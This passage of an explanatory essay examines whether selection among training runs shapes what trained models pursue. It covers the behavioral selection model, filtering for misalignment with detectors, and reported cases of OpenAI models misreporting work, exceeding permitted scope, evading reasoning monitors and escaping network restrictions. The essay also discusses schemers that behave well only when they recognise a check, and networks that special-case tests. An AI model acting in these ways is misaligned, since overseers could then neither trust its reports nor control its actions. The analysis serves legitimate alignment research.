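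On Countdown, EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. The model was an RWKV-7, a recurrent design that needs little memory for each answer, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on one GPU, while GRPO could generate 64. On Qwen models, which are ordinary transformers, the two methods performed similarly. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares evolution strategies with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its title indicates that they tie on accuracy.

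A population of 30 works surprisingly well given how little each update aligns with the gradient. For a model with 7 billion weights, the formula gives a cosine similarity of less than 0.0001, so the two are almost perpendicular. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few directions in weight space may matter for fine-tuning. If the score depended on just 100 directions, the cosine similarity within those directions would be nearly 0.5, and noise in the other directions would have little effect.

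An experiment by Kaya and Hashemi fits this explanation. They halved the squared error of EGGROLL's updates without any extra evaluations. In 13 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, the more accurate updates made no clear difference to the final result. Using the method to make more updates in the same time did help. The largest model's score on one maths benchmark rose from 44.7% to 52.8% with about 520 updates in 29 hours instead of 200. The learning rate stayed fixed in these comparisons, and the more accurate updates might have helped more with a higher one.

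### Random guessing around pretrained weights

Gan and Isola went further and removed the sequence of updates. Their method, RandOpt, trains only by best-of-N selection. It makes thousands of copies of a pretrained model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, scores every copy on a small training set, and keeps the best K. Those K models then vote on the answer to each new question.

With K = 50, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies at equal training compute. The comparisons covered models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and tasks in maths, programming, writing and chemistry. Because the guesses are independent, they can all run at once. On 200 processors, testing 2,000 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model took 3.2 minutes and gave 70% accuracy on Countdown.

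The vote accounts for much of this success. A single selected model did substantially worse than 50 together, and the PPO and GRPO models in the main comparison answered each question only once. When models trained by PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies also voted over 50 answers on Countdown, they reached about 79%. Using RandOpt also takes a lot of computation, since every question needs 50 answers. To reduce this, Gan and Isola did use gradient descent, training one model to imitate the group. This brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 58.8% to 74.9% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, compared with 76.4% for the vote.

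Some of the improvement was also superficial. A 3-billion-parameter model gained about 31 points on GSM8K, 19 of them from questions it had already solved but answered in the wrong format and 12 from questions it had previously got wrong. GRPO's gains were a similar mixture.

RandOpt works because good weights are common near a large pretrained model. The share of random changes that improved a model's score by a given margin grew steadily with model size. Around the largest models, good weights were so dense that the researchers compare them to a thicket. The helpful changes mostly improved one task and worsened others, which is why voting helps.

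Choosing the best of 5,000 guesses supplies at most 12.3 bits of selection, so pretraining with gradient descent had already done nearly all of the search for a region where so little selection was enough. The same method scored close to zero on untrained networks of every size tested, and it failed to improve a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters. The gains also levelled off as the number of guesses grew, so it is unclear whether guessing can teach a model anything far beyond its existing abilities.

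### Training a language model from scratch

In the most ambitious test starting from random weights, Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small recurrent language model. The model had six layers of 256 units and used only 8-bit integers, which ordinary gradient training handles poorly. They tried population sizes from 2 to 1,048,576.

The model did far worse with a population of two than with larger populations. Its best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by ordinary SGD with the same amount of data per step.

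This shows that evolution strategies can train a language model from scratch, but the largest population used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer. The two models also had different designs, and developers don't usually train transformers with plain SGD. Both models were weak. For comparison, the small model in Karpathy's autoresearch task, trained on different text, starts at about 0.99 bits per byte.

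The compute required may also grow quickly with network size. In the linear model of sampling error, a network with ten times as many weights needs about ten times as many copies for an equally accurate gradient, and each copy takes more compute to run. Backpropagation avoids this problem because it computes the slope for every weight with only as much compute as a few evaluations of the network. Fine-tuning seems to avoid it because few directions matter, but the strong effect of population size here suggests that training from scratch avoids it less.

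Pure selection can replace gradient descent when the network and dataset are small, and sometimes when fine-tuning a large pretrained model. Genetic algorithms have trained networks with a few million weights from scratch, mostly in reinforcement learning. The gradient-free successes with billions of weights all started from models already trained by gradient descent.

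## Does choosing among runs shape what the trained model pursues?

The outer loop can make training more reliable, and it may also affect how goal-directed the trained model is and which goals it pursues. Runs with similar scores can behave differently in new situations, as the hundred BERT models did when McCoy's team tested them on HANS. If some of those differences are in what the networks pursue, a developer who picks one run over another is also choosing between goals, perhaps without knowing it.

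Two coding agents might each complete 90% of a set of programming tasks but behave differently when they lack permission to change a file. The first stops and asks, while the second finds a way around the restriction. If the tasks never involve restricted files, the agents get the same score and the choice between them is arbitrary. If some tasks are easier to finish by changing a restricted file, selecting by score favours the second agent. If the developer also checks for unauthorised changes, selection favours the first.

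### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model is meant to predict which motivations training will produce. It appeared on the forum LessWrong and on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, any computation inside a network that influences what the network does, such as a motivation or a habit. A pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that leads to its own selection.

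Suppose reinforcement learning rewards a network for writing code that passes automated tests. One pattern leads the network to solve the problem as the user intended, and passes 90% of the time. Another leads it to recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without solving the problem, and passes 95% of the time. If each pattern's influence grew in proportion to its reward, the odds in favour of cheating would grow by a factor of 95/90 each round, so even odds would become more than 200 to 1 after 100 rounds. Real gradient steps don't follow this rule exactly, but it shows how a small advantage can compound within a single run, much as selection accumulates in population-based training.

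The model represents the process as a causal graph, a diagram of what a network's actions can lead to. Passing a test leads to reward, reward strengthens the pattern behind the action, and a strengthened pattern is more likely to influence behaviour once the network is deployed. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to influence behaviour in deployment are those whose actions during training do most to cause that influence.

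Several very different patterns meet this description. Fitness-seekers aim directly at being selected, or at something closely tied to selection, such as reward. Schemers have some other long-term goal and try to get selected because deployment would give them the power to pursue it. Kludges are collections of narrower drives, such as flattering users or special-casing tests, that happen to score well on the training tasks.

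The model's author emphasised in a 2026 clarification that the best-adapted patterns of all three kinds behave the same way in training, so they all cheat if cheating is rewarded. A developer who sees a network cheat on tests therefore learns little about its motives. The patterns differ in what they do after training. A network that pursues reward in general might find new ways to get it as its abilities grow, while a kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

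### What a held-out check changes

Suppose the developers add a check before deployment. They give the finished network some new programming tasks, read its code by hand, and discard the network if it cheated, but they don't use the result in any gradient step.

The check adds a second route to influence in the causal graph. Reward still strengthens patterns during training, but a network must now also satisfy the developers before it can be deployed. This disadvantages patterns that aim only at reward, because the check gives none. If a reward-seeking network treats the check as another graded task, it cheats as it did in training, and the developers see it. If it detects that the task is ungraded, it has no particular reason to behave well.

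By contrast, a network that aims to be deployed can cheat in training, where cheating is rewarded, and write honest code in the check to avoid being discarded. Both behaviors help it get deployed.

| What the network pursues | In training | In the check | In deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user intended | Solves the problem, and sometimes fails the tests | Solves the problem | Much the same |
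| Reward | Cheats | Probably cheats | Exploits whatever it treats as reward |
| A kludge of narrower drives | Cheats | Cheats if the task resembles training | Hard to predict on unfamiliar tasks |
| Long-term power | Cheats | Solves the problem, if it recognises the check | May work against its developers |

Suppose 40% of runs produce a network with the intended motivation, 40% a reward-seeker and 20% a schemer. Suppose also that reward-seekers pass the check 20% of the time, and the other two kinds pass 90% of the time. The check then removes most of the reward-seekers, and their share falls from 40% of all networks to 13% of those that pass. The share with the intended motivation rises from 40% to 58%, but the share of schemers also rises, from 20% to 29%. There is still one schemer for every two networks with the intended motivation, because both kinds pass equally often.

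The 90% pass rate for schemers is a strong assumption. To pass, a scheming network has to recognise the check, work out what the developers are looking for, and behave accordingly every time. Developers can make this harder with checks that closely resemble real use. The argument therefore matters more for networks that are better at telling checks from real use.

### A filter with known error rates

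A network is misaligned if it pursues something its developers did not intend. Suppose half of all runs produce a misaligned network, and the developers have a test that misses 20% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 independent runs, we would expect:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 500 aligned networks | 450 | 50 |
| 500 misaligned networks | 100 | 400 |

Of the 550 networks that pass, 100 are misaligned. That is 18%, much lower than the 50% a developer would face without a test. Finding a network that passes takes 1.8 runs on average, which is few by the standards of selection.

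As with any imperfect test, the 18% stays the same however many runs the developer tries. To lower it, the developer needs a better training recipe or a better test. Adding a second test with the same error rates would lower it to 4.7% if the two tests made independent errors. Their errors might not be independent, because a network that passes one test by recognising it may well recognise the other.

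This calculation assumes that the developer takes the first network that passes. Training many networks and keeping the one with the highest score can be worse. Suppose one run in a hundred produces a network that recognises the test and gets a perfect score, which no other network reaches. The first network to pass would be one of these about 2% of the time, but the highest scorer out of 100 would be one 63% of the time.

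The example follows MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), which uses more pessimistic numbers. Only 10% of runs are aligned, and the test is right 90% of the time for aligned and misaligned networks alike. A network that passes then has a 50% chance of being aligned.

MacDermott mainly argues that the same test gives a much worse result if developers train on it. He assumes that any misaligned network that fails the test is very close, in weight space, to a misaligned network that passes. If the loss penalizes failure, gradient steps will probably lead to a nearby network that hides its misalignment rather than to a more distant aligned one. The network then passes, but the chance that it is aligned stays near 10%. He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a phrase. The test works on strangers in the street,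 but if a poster announces the phrase and a large prize in advance, anyone can look up the translation.

He concludes that using a detector in training is "doomed", but that using it to accept or reject finished networks is a good idea. The first claim is too strong as a general rule, because whether training on a detector fails depends on how easily a network can pass it without being aligned. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to his post, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with alignment. Its author thinks it is better to use some of them in training and hold others in reserve.

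The choice also depends on how common aligned networks are. MacDermott accepts that if 1% of runs produce aligned networks, and these are twice as likely to pass as the rest, a network that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. In that case filtering isn't enough, and the developer needs a recipe that produces aligned networks more often.

### Adjusting the recipe after each rejection

When a network fails a test, developers usually look at why it failed and change the training recipe before the next run. If the network gave deceptive reports of its work, they might add training examples that reward honest ones. The next run is then no longer an independent draw, because information about the test has entered the training process.

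Some of these changes will make aligned networks more common. Others will only teach networks to be honest in situations that look like the test, which raises the share of misaligned networks that it misses. Suppose half of the runs continue to be misaligned while the test gradually loses its power:

| Misaligned networks that the test misses | All networks that pass | Accepted networks that are misaligned |
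|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55% | 18% |
| 40% | 65% | 31% |
| 60% | 75% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% |

In the last row, the test passes both kinds of network equally often, so it can't tell them apart. MacDermott expects training on the detector to lead to this result. Repeated adjustment approaches the same result more slowly, because each change requires a person's judgement and a full training run.

The developer cannot tell from the pass rate whether more networks are aligned or the test is missing more misaligned ones. Suppose the share of networks that pass rises from 55% to 69% after several adjustments. If the share of aligned networks has grown from 50% to 70%, only 9% of accepted networks are misaligned. If that share is still 50% and the test now misses 48% of misaligned networks, 35% of accepted networks are misaligned.

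This is a form of overfitting to a validation score. MacDermott acknowledges that real validation can go wrong in this way, but says the problem is much smaller in practice than overfitting in training. That is true of ordinary accuracy, where nothing in the network is working to pass the validation test. It is less clear for a network that can recognise an alignment test.

One protection is to hold back a second alignment test until the end, like an ordinary test set. Another is to limit how many adjustments the developers make. A post on Redwood Research's blog, co-written by Westover and Khandelwal, describes a similar precaution in reinforcement learning. When a learned model supplies the reward, researchers limit the number of training steps because, with enough steps, the network learns to exploit errors in the reward model.

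### If every seed gives the same motivations

The 18% also depends on runs differing in whether they are aligned. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a network's behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly alter how the network behaves in unfamiliar situations, and early interventions can have large effects. If it is low, runs with similar recipes end up behaving much the same, whatever happens during training.

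If path dependence is low enough that every seed yields the same motivations, choosing among seeds cannot help. Suppose half of all recipes produce aligned networks from every seed, and the other half always produce misaligned ones. The developer doesn't know which kind this recipe is, and keeps trying new seeds until a network passes the test. The test has the same error rates as before, and its errors are independent across runs. The table shows how likely the accepted network is to be misaligned.

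| Rejections before the first pass | If runs differ independently | If every seed gives the same motivations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 18% | 64% |
| 2 | 18% | 93% |
| 3 | 18% | 99% |

In the last column, each rejection is evidence that the recipe itself is bad. After three rejections, a pass is almost certainly an error. Developers who always keep training networks until one passes will end up with a misaligned network half the time, the same rate as with no test.

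The remedy is to change the recipe after a rejection or two. This is consistent with the warning about adjusting the recipe as long as the next one doesn't depend on how the last one failed. In MacDermott's example, the developer draws each new recipe at random from an existing list of ideas. But different recipes can share a flaw. One commenter on his post expects that either many alignment ideas will work or almost none will. MacDermott agreed that testing helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but he doubted that everything would work even if alignment is easy.

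Researchers don't know how path-dependent a model's motivations are. The HANS result suggests high path dependence, because changing only the seed altered how BERT generalized. The strong correlation between the functions that SGD finds and those that random sampling finds suggests low path dependence. Neither result measures motivations, and neither involves a large model trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may be more path-dependent, because the network's behaviour affects the data it learns from next.

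The motivation a network ends up with could also depend on which one first became good enough to earn full marks. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so if a kludge already earns full marks on every answer, the reward no longer pushes the network towards any other motivation.

This limits the behavioral selection model. Its causal graph shows which patterns would do well under selection, but not which ones training will reach first. Its author acknowledges that the model leaves out many of the concrete ways motivations arise, and that the claim about identical behaviour in training assumes a single best way to behave.

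In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger handles the uncertainty by estimating the risk separately for high and low path dependence. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training as a means to some other end, as a schemer does. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith also gives arguments about the path that training takes towards or away from scheming, but warns that they may be irrelevant. If SGD in effect compares whole classes of network and favours one, it could reach that class by almost any path. Choosing among seeds would then matter little, and the result would depend mainly on which class SGD favours.

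### Motivations that change after selection

Another objection to the behavioral selection model is that networks might form their goals by thinking about them. A network that reasons at length could notice that two of its drives conflict and resolve the conflict in a way that no reward ever favoured. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised this objection, and the model's author agreed in the 2026 clarification that reflection might be the main cause of AI motivations.

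The author compares AI systems with people, whose motivations come in large part from culture as well as from natural selection. Copies of an AI system that have lasting memories and communicate with one another could develop something similar while in use. For now, the author thinks AI systems lose coherence over very long tasks too easily for this to go far.

If motivations can change in these ways, even a perfect test of a finished network would not guarantee what it pursues after months of use or further training. The Redwood post written with Westover and Khandelwal argues that AI systems become more likely to be misaligned the more often they are modified. Developers who rely on a filter would therefore have to reapply it after each significant change, and each use gives them another chance to adjust to it.

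### The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, without checking back for instructions.

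Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and having it push through obstacles.

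The two coding agents at the start of this section differ in the same way. GPT-6.1 Astra would tend to do better on a test of how many tasks an agent finishes, but it did worse on OpenAI's tests of scope and honesty. The behavioral selection model suggests that one possible cause is training that rewards agents for finishing tasks and rarely penalises them for exceeding their permission, which would strengthen patterns that lead them to do so. This is only a guess, and OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression.

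The test results don't show the motive either. An agent that misreports its work might be aiming for a good rating, or it might have picked up a habit of sounding successful. OpenAI could reject the model without knowing which, because either would make it unreliable. But the motive affects what the developers should change before they try again.

Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model rather than start over. In a separate case around the same time, the company paused training of its most capable models because an agent had got around its network restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI said this agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Training resumed after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*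 (2026).

On 17 November, less than two months after the rejection, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model, compares it with the previous release, GPT-6 Astra. According to the main findings, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault, but the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 was better or worse than GPT-6.1 in this respect.

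GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz therefore argues that similar scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. A good result is less informative when a network recognises the test, since it could have behaved well just because it was being tested, though recognising a test is not evidence of scheming.

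It is unclear whether OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra from the rejected model's weights, or how much it used the failed tests to guide the changes. If it did use the tests, GPT-6.2 was not an independent draw, and passing them is weaker evidence of alignment than it would have been for a model trained without knowledge of the earlier failure.

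## Should the goal-directedness be credited to gradient descent or to the selection above it?

In the earlier example, each of ten runs has a 30% chance of producing a network that works, and a reliable test picks out a working network if there is one, so the procedure succeeds 97% of the time. Gradient descent set every weight in the chosen network, but choosing a run without the test would succeed only 30% of the time.

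The question here is whether gradient descent or the selection above it deserves credit for the reliability of the training process. The answer affects what a developer should fix when training stops working, and how much someone else can expect from the same recipe if they run it only once. Whether the finished network pursues goals of its own is a separate question.

### A ball, a robot and a tree

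In *The ground of optimization*, Flint argues that it often makes no sense to ask which part of an optimizing system does the optimizing. His example is a person working to make money. They would stop earning if their liver failed, so a simple test of necessity would count the liver as an optimizer of their bank balance. Flint thinks the question is mistaken because the behaviour belongs to the whole system. When a planet orbits a star, neither body is the part that does the orbiting. Similarly, a car can't move without its fuel pump, but that doesn't make the pump the source of the car's motion.

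On this view, the ten runs and the test form one optimizing system with a wider basin of attraction than any single run. Flint uses a ball in a valley to show how adding a part can widen a basin. The ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley unless a barrier across the slope stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball, valley and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball and valley alone. When there is no barrier, gravity brings the ball to the bottom without the robot's help.

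Gradient descent resembles the slope and the outer loop resembles the robot, because gradient steps correct for ordinary noise in the weights, while the outer loop can replace a run that has diverged.

The robot also adds new ways to fail. Flint points out that flipping one sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. Selection can fail in the same way. If a sign error made the developer keep the worst of the ten networks, the procedure would work only if all ten runs succeeded. The chance of that is 0.3^10, or about six in a million, compared with 30% without selection.

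Training is easier to separate into parts than a planet and its star, which weakens the case for crediting only the whole. A developer can run gradient descent without selection, measure how often it works, then add selection and measure again. Flint says only that the question *often* has no answer, and he accepts that some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, divide cleanly into an engine and an object. Crediting the whole also doesn't help a developer decide which part to fix.

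Flint's example of a tree supports a partial division of the credit. He imagines a sealed region, 100 metres on each side, containing one tree. The tree grows towards its full size even if someone cuts off its branches. Flint says that natural selection might explain how the tree came to exist but does not drive its growth, and that no part of the sealed region corresponds to natural selection.

A large model trained once, with settings from a search on small models, is in much the same position. The search ended before the final run began, and deleting its records would not change any of the run's gradient steps. The run has a good learning rate because of the search, but its loss falls because of the gradient steps.

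The comparison works less well when selection continues during training. Population-based training overwrites weights, and monitoring programs restart large runs from checkpoints. These act more like a gardener who digs up failing trees and replants cuttings from healthy ones. The division of credit also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If Flint had sealed off a whole forest for a million years, natural selection would have been one of the processes inside.

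### Who is the lead designer?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that an automated search is unlikely to discover artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) from scratch, the way evolution discovered the human brain. This is a reason to give gradient descent most of the credit for goal-directedness.

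He says the comparison with evolution holds only if the outer algorithm is the "lead designer", the one that works out what the inner algorithm is and how it operates. A hyperparameter search does not qualify, because it adjusts a few settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, in code that people wrote and understand.

Byrnes places the two levels differently from most discussions of hyperparameter search. In his example of a network that learns to play Pac-Man, gradient descent is the outer algorithm and the trained network is the inner one. Gradient descent can be a lead designer in this sense, because it finds a method for turning pixels into moves, and the programmers never specified that method and may not be able to read it.

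He also argues that, as a general rule, automated search suits algorithms that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. Learning algorithms can take weeks to run, but they depend on a few simple principles, so people can design them directly. Byrnes therefore compares the genome to the training code, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult to the trained network, with engineers taking the place of evolution.

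Counting bits of selection also supports crediting gradient descent. If one weight setting in 2^100 is good enough and a single training run succeeds 30% of the time, gradient descent supplies about 98.3 bits. Selecting among ten runs raises the chance of success to 97%, which adds another 1.7 bits. Selecting among ten random weight settings instead would raise the chance only to about ten in 2^100, and searches without gradients have trained networks from scratch only at modest scales.

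But these 1.7 bits turn a procedure that usually fails into one that nearly always works. Gradient descent deserves almost all the credit for the network's content, but a single setting can determine how reliable the procedure is. For example, a run produces nothing useful if its learning rate is far too high.

Byrnes's argument also gives much of the credit to engineers, whose work includes a good deal of selection. The "usual engineering approach" he describes involves trial and error, testing and repeated revision. A person who compares runs and keeps the best settings is operating an outer loop. But some engineering is based on understanding instead. For example, muP's rule that the learning rate should shrink as the network gets wider was derived from the network's structure.

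AI agents that edit training code also make it harder to separate the outer loop's contribution from gradient descent's, because they can change more than a handful of settings. So far, this has not clearly given the outer loop a leading role in design. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, the agent that could rewrite the code only tied with a classical method that tuned 14 numbers.

### Evolution and deleted learners

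Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* makes a related argument. A "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in AI abilities that existing safety methods fail to keep up with. People who expect one often point to humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a period too short for evolution to have changed the brain much.

Pope describes evolution as an outer optimizer that works on inner learners. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry information forward. Pope estimates that a brain which updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one step.

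Human culture got around this loss by passing knowledge from one generation to the next. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He thinks human abilities grew so quickly because people stopped losing nearly everything each generation had learned, so the learning process itself did not need to improve suddenly.

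He argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their compute into one large run, where each gradient step builds on the last, rather than into millions of small networks that they train briefly and delete. If this is right, the inner loop already does nearly all of the optimizing, and the outer loop has little left to contribute.

Pope's account of what passes between generations also separates kinds of selection. A developer who keeps the best of ten runs deletes nine networks along with everything they learned. A hyperparameter search passes on only settings, much as animals pass on only genes. Population-based training is closer to culture because it passes on learned weights, so a copied network starts from what its parent had learned.

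Pope doubted that all the tuning behind GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, had used as much compute as its final training run. His view that developers put most of their compute into final runs does not fit newer figures. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and training compute. The rest included work other than tuning, and even a ratio of roughly ten to one is far below a billion to one, so Pope's contrast with evolution still holds.

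Compute is also a poor measure of credit. Nearly all the computation in a hyperparameter search consists of gradient steps inside the candidate runs, while comparing ten scores takes almost none. High compute use therefore doesn't show whether gradient descent or selection made the result reliable.

Another reply is that selection can go wrong without any inner learners. If evolution had selected behaviours directly, instead of producing brains that learn them, it could still have favoured behaviours that led to reproduction only in the ancestral environment. Selection among networks has the same weakness, since two networks that differ only on inputs the test leaves out get the same score.

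Pope's essay gives a partial answer. He argues that modern humans are more like a new training run than a trained network that meets new inputs, because each person starts with a human genome and learns in today's environment. This is a fair description of evolution, and it also fits a developer who reuses old hyperparameters on new data, but not one who picks a finished network and deploys it, because then the same weights do meet new inputs.

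### The outer loop as a backstop

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, credits selection because gradient descent can very reliably reach the wrong target. The essay describes many systems as having two levels of optimization. The inner level learns quickly from plentiful feedback but may optimize for the wrong thing, while the outer level is slow and wasteful but responds to the outcome that matters.

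One of his examples is a company in a market. The company can plan by any internal measure, such as its number of daily users, but if it never makes money, it eventually goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy alone would give the company only one bit of feedback on billions of decisions, without showing whether the problem was the accountant or the location of its headquarters. So the learning happens at the inner level, within the company, and the outer level, the market, removes companies whose learning has gone too far wrong.

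Gwern sees the same structure in the Capture the Flag agents, where selection for winning could correct an agent whose internal rewards had led it away from that goal. On this argument, selection deserves credit because it keeps training directed at the intended target, even though it contributes few of the details.

Byrnes and Gwern both discuss AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. Byrnes emphasises that people wrote every aspect of its learning algorithm, except perhaps the values of some settings. Gwern mentions it as a system that benefited from the two-level approach. These descriptions are compatible, because people can write all the learning rules and still need selection to keep the agents aimed at winning.

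Evolution needs variation, selection and accurate copying. Gwern argues that companies don't improve like living things because they can't copy themselves accurately. Companies vary, and bankruptcy selects among them, but a new division may lack whatever made its parent successful. Developers can copy a neural network exactly, so improvements from selection can accumulate in population-based training.

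The essay acknowledges limits to the argument. It says that the inner loss "does the bulk of the learning". It also reports a 2017 comparison in which an evolutionary method needed three to ten times as many samples as methods that traced credit back through the network's weights, and more on harder problems.

A more serious problem is that the outer loop is only as good as its score. In Capture the Flag, the developers wanted agents that won, and they could select for winning directly. A chatbot's real objective is hard to score, so the outer loop may optimize for the wrong thing as much as the inner loop does.

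### What does a filter explain?

Philosophers of biology have long argued about what selection can explain. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. Each child learned to read before applying, so the admission rule explains why the room is full of readers but not why any particular child can read. He concludes that natural selection can likewise explain why a trait is common in a population but not why a particular organism has it.

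Keeping the best of N runs is much like admission to Sober's classroom. Each network finishes training before the developer compares the scores. If the developer had kept the worst network, the best one would have had the same weights, but nobody would have used it. Selection explains why the developer ended up with a working network, but not why that network works, which depends on its seed, data and gradient steps.

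Something can explain why an organism exists without explaining why it has one trait rather than another. Sober's 1995 reply to his critics, quoted at length in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (Birch, 2012), shows how easily these two questions are confused. In his example, his taste for sweet things explains why he has a dessert in front of him, but not why it is cake instead of ice cream.

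Sober supports his conclusion with a counterfactual test. Suppose selection favoured trait G over trait B, and some organism has G. If selection had favoured B instead, the organism's parent would either have had no offspring or have had offspring with the same traits as before, so the organism would never have had B. Sober infers that selection doesn't help to explain why it has G.

Birch objects that this test rules out obvious causes when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. For example, a traveller might be stuck in London because leaves are blocking the track and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would alone have got the traveller to Paris. By this test, both are therefore irrelevant, though together they are the whole explanation.

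The ten runs often have the same structure. If each run has a 30% chance of success, there is about an 85% chance that at least two of them work. In those cases, if the chosen run had failed, the developer would have released another working network. The simple test would then imply that the chosen run's success doesn't help explain why the released network works, which is absurd.

Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens. We construct the most plausible story in which the other outcome happens, then look for the events that would have to change. For the ten runs, one plausible story of a broken release is that a run failed and the test missed it. Both the training and the test appear in the explanation, so this method gives some credit to each, but it doesn't determine how much.

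Karen Neander replies to Sober that cumulative selection does more than filter. Suppose a useful organ requires ten changes, each building on the one before. Selection makes organisms with the first change more common, so the second change is more likely to occur in an organism that already has the first, and so on. Selection therefore affects which new variants arise, as well as which survive.

This describes population-based training well. In the four-member example, selection changed where the later gradient steps started. Member D overtook C only because it had first copied C's position, and it would not have done so if the population had copied its worst member instead of its best.

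Sober agreed that cumulative selection helps explain how adaptations arise in a population, but he still denied that it explains why an individual has them. The remaining dispute is partly about what makes an organism the individual it is. Sober's argument works only if an organism could not have had a different parent. Birch grants this for the sake of argument, but remarks that it would be surprising if selection's explanatory power depended on such metaphysics.

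In population-based training, we can identify the individuals in two ways. If D is the fourth worker in the population, selection changed D's weights halfway through training. If D is a particular set of weights and its descendants, selection ended D and replaced it with a child of C. The computation is the same either way, so the choice has no practical importance for training, and it is still clear which networks come to exist.

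*Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?*, a 2005 paper by Bence Nanay, starts from two arguments against the claim that selection explains adaptation. One is that selection only removes individuals, so it explains why some disappear but not why the survivors have their traits. The other is that selection happens to populations, while adaptations belong to individuals. Nanay replies that because resources are limited, removing some individuals can affect what happens to others.

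Limited resources also matter in successive halving, even though no network copies another's weights. The earlier example spent 405 units of training on 81 configurations, which would have been 5 units each if divided equally. Because the method removed weak candidates, the last survivor got 81 units, so selection explains part of why that network became good. In the best-of-ten case, each run has its own fixed budget, so removing the others gives it no extra training.

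### Dividing the credit by counterfactuals

If both loops contribute, how much does each contribute? The example of the ten runs gives four cases to compare. We assume that ten random guesses have almost no chance of finding a working network.

| Gradient descent | Selection among ten | Chance of a working network |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 |

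One way to divide the credit is to remove each part and measure how much the chance of goal-directedness falls. It falls by 0.97 without gradient descent and by 0.67 without selection. These drops add up to 1.64, which is more than the total to be divided.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It adds the parts one at a time, records how much each raises the result, and averages over every possible order. With two parts there are only two orders:

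Gradient descent: ½(0.30 − 0) + ½(0.97 − 0) ≈ 0.64

Selection: ½(0 − 0) + ½(0.97 − 0.30) ≈ 0.34

Before rounding, the shares add up to 0.97, so gradient descent gets about two thirds of the credit. But this result depends on choices that the facts about training do not settle.

| How we set up the comparison | Gradient descent | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| An easier task, where one random guess in twenty works | 0.41 | 0.51 |
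| Starting from a developer who already uses gradient descent | Taken as given | 0.67 |
| Starting from a developer who already tests ten candidates | 0.97 | Taken as given |
| Gradient descent counted as two parts | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Selection counted as two parts | 0.52 | 0.45 |

In the second row, a single guess works 5% of the time and at least one of ten guesses works 40% of the time. Selection is now useful without gradients, and it gets the larger share of the credit. Each gradient-descent run still works 30% of the time, so the credit has shifted only because guessing works more often.

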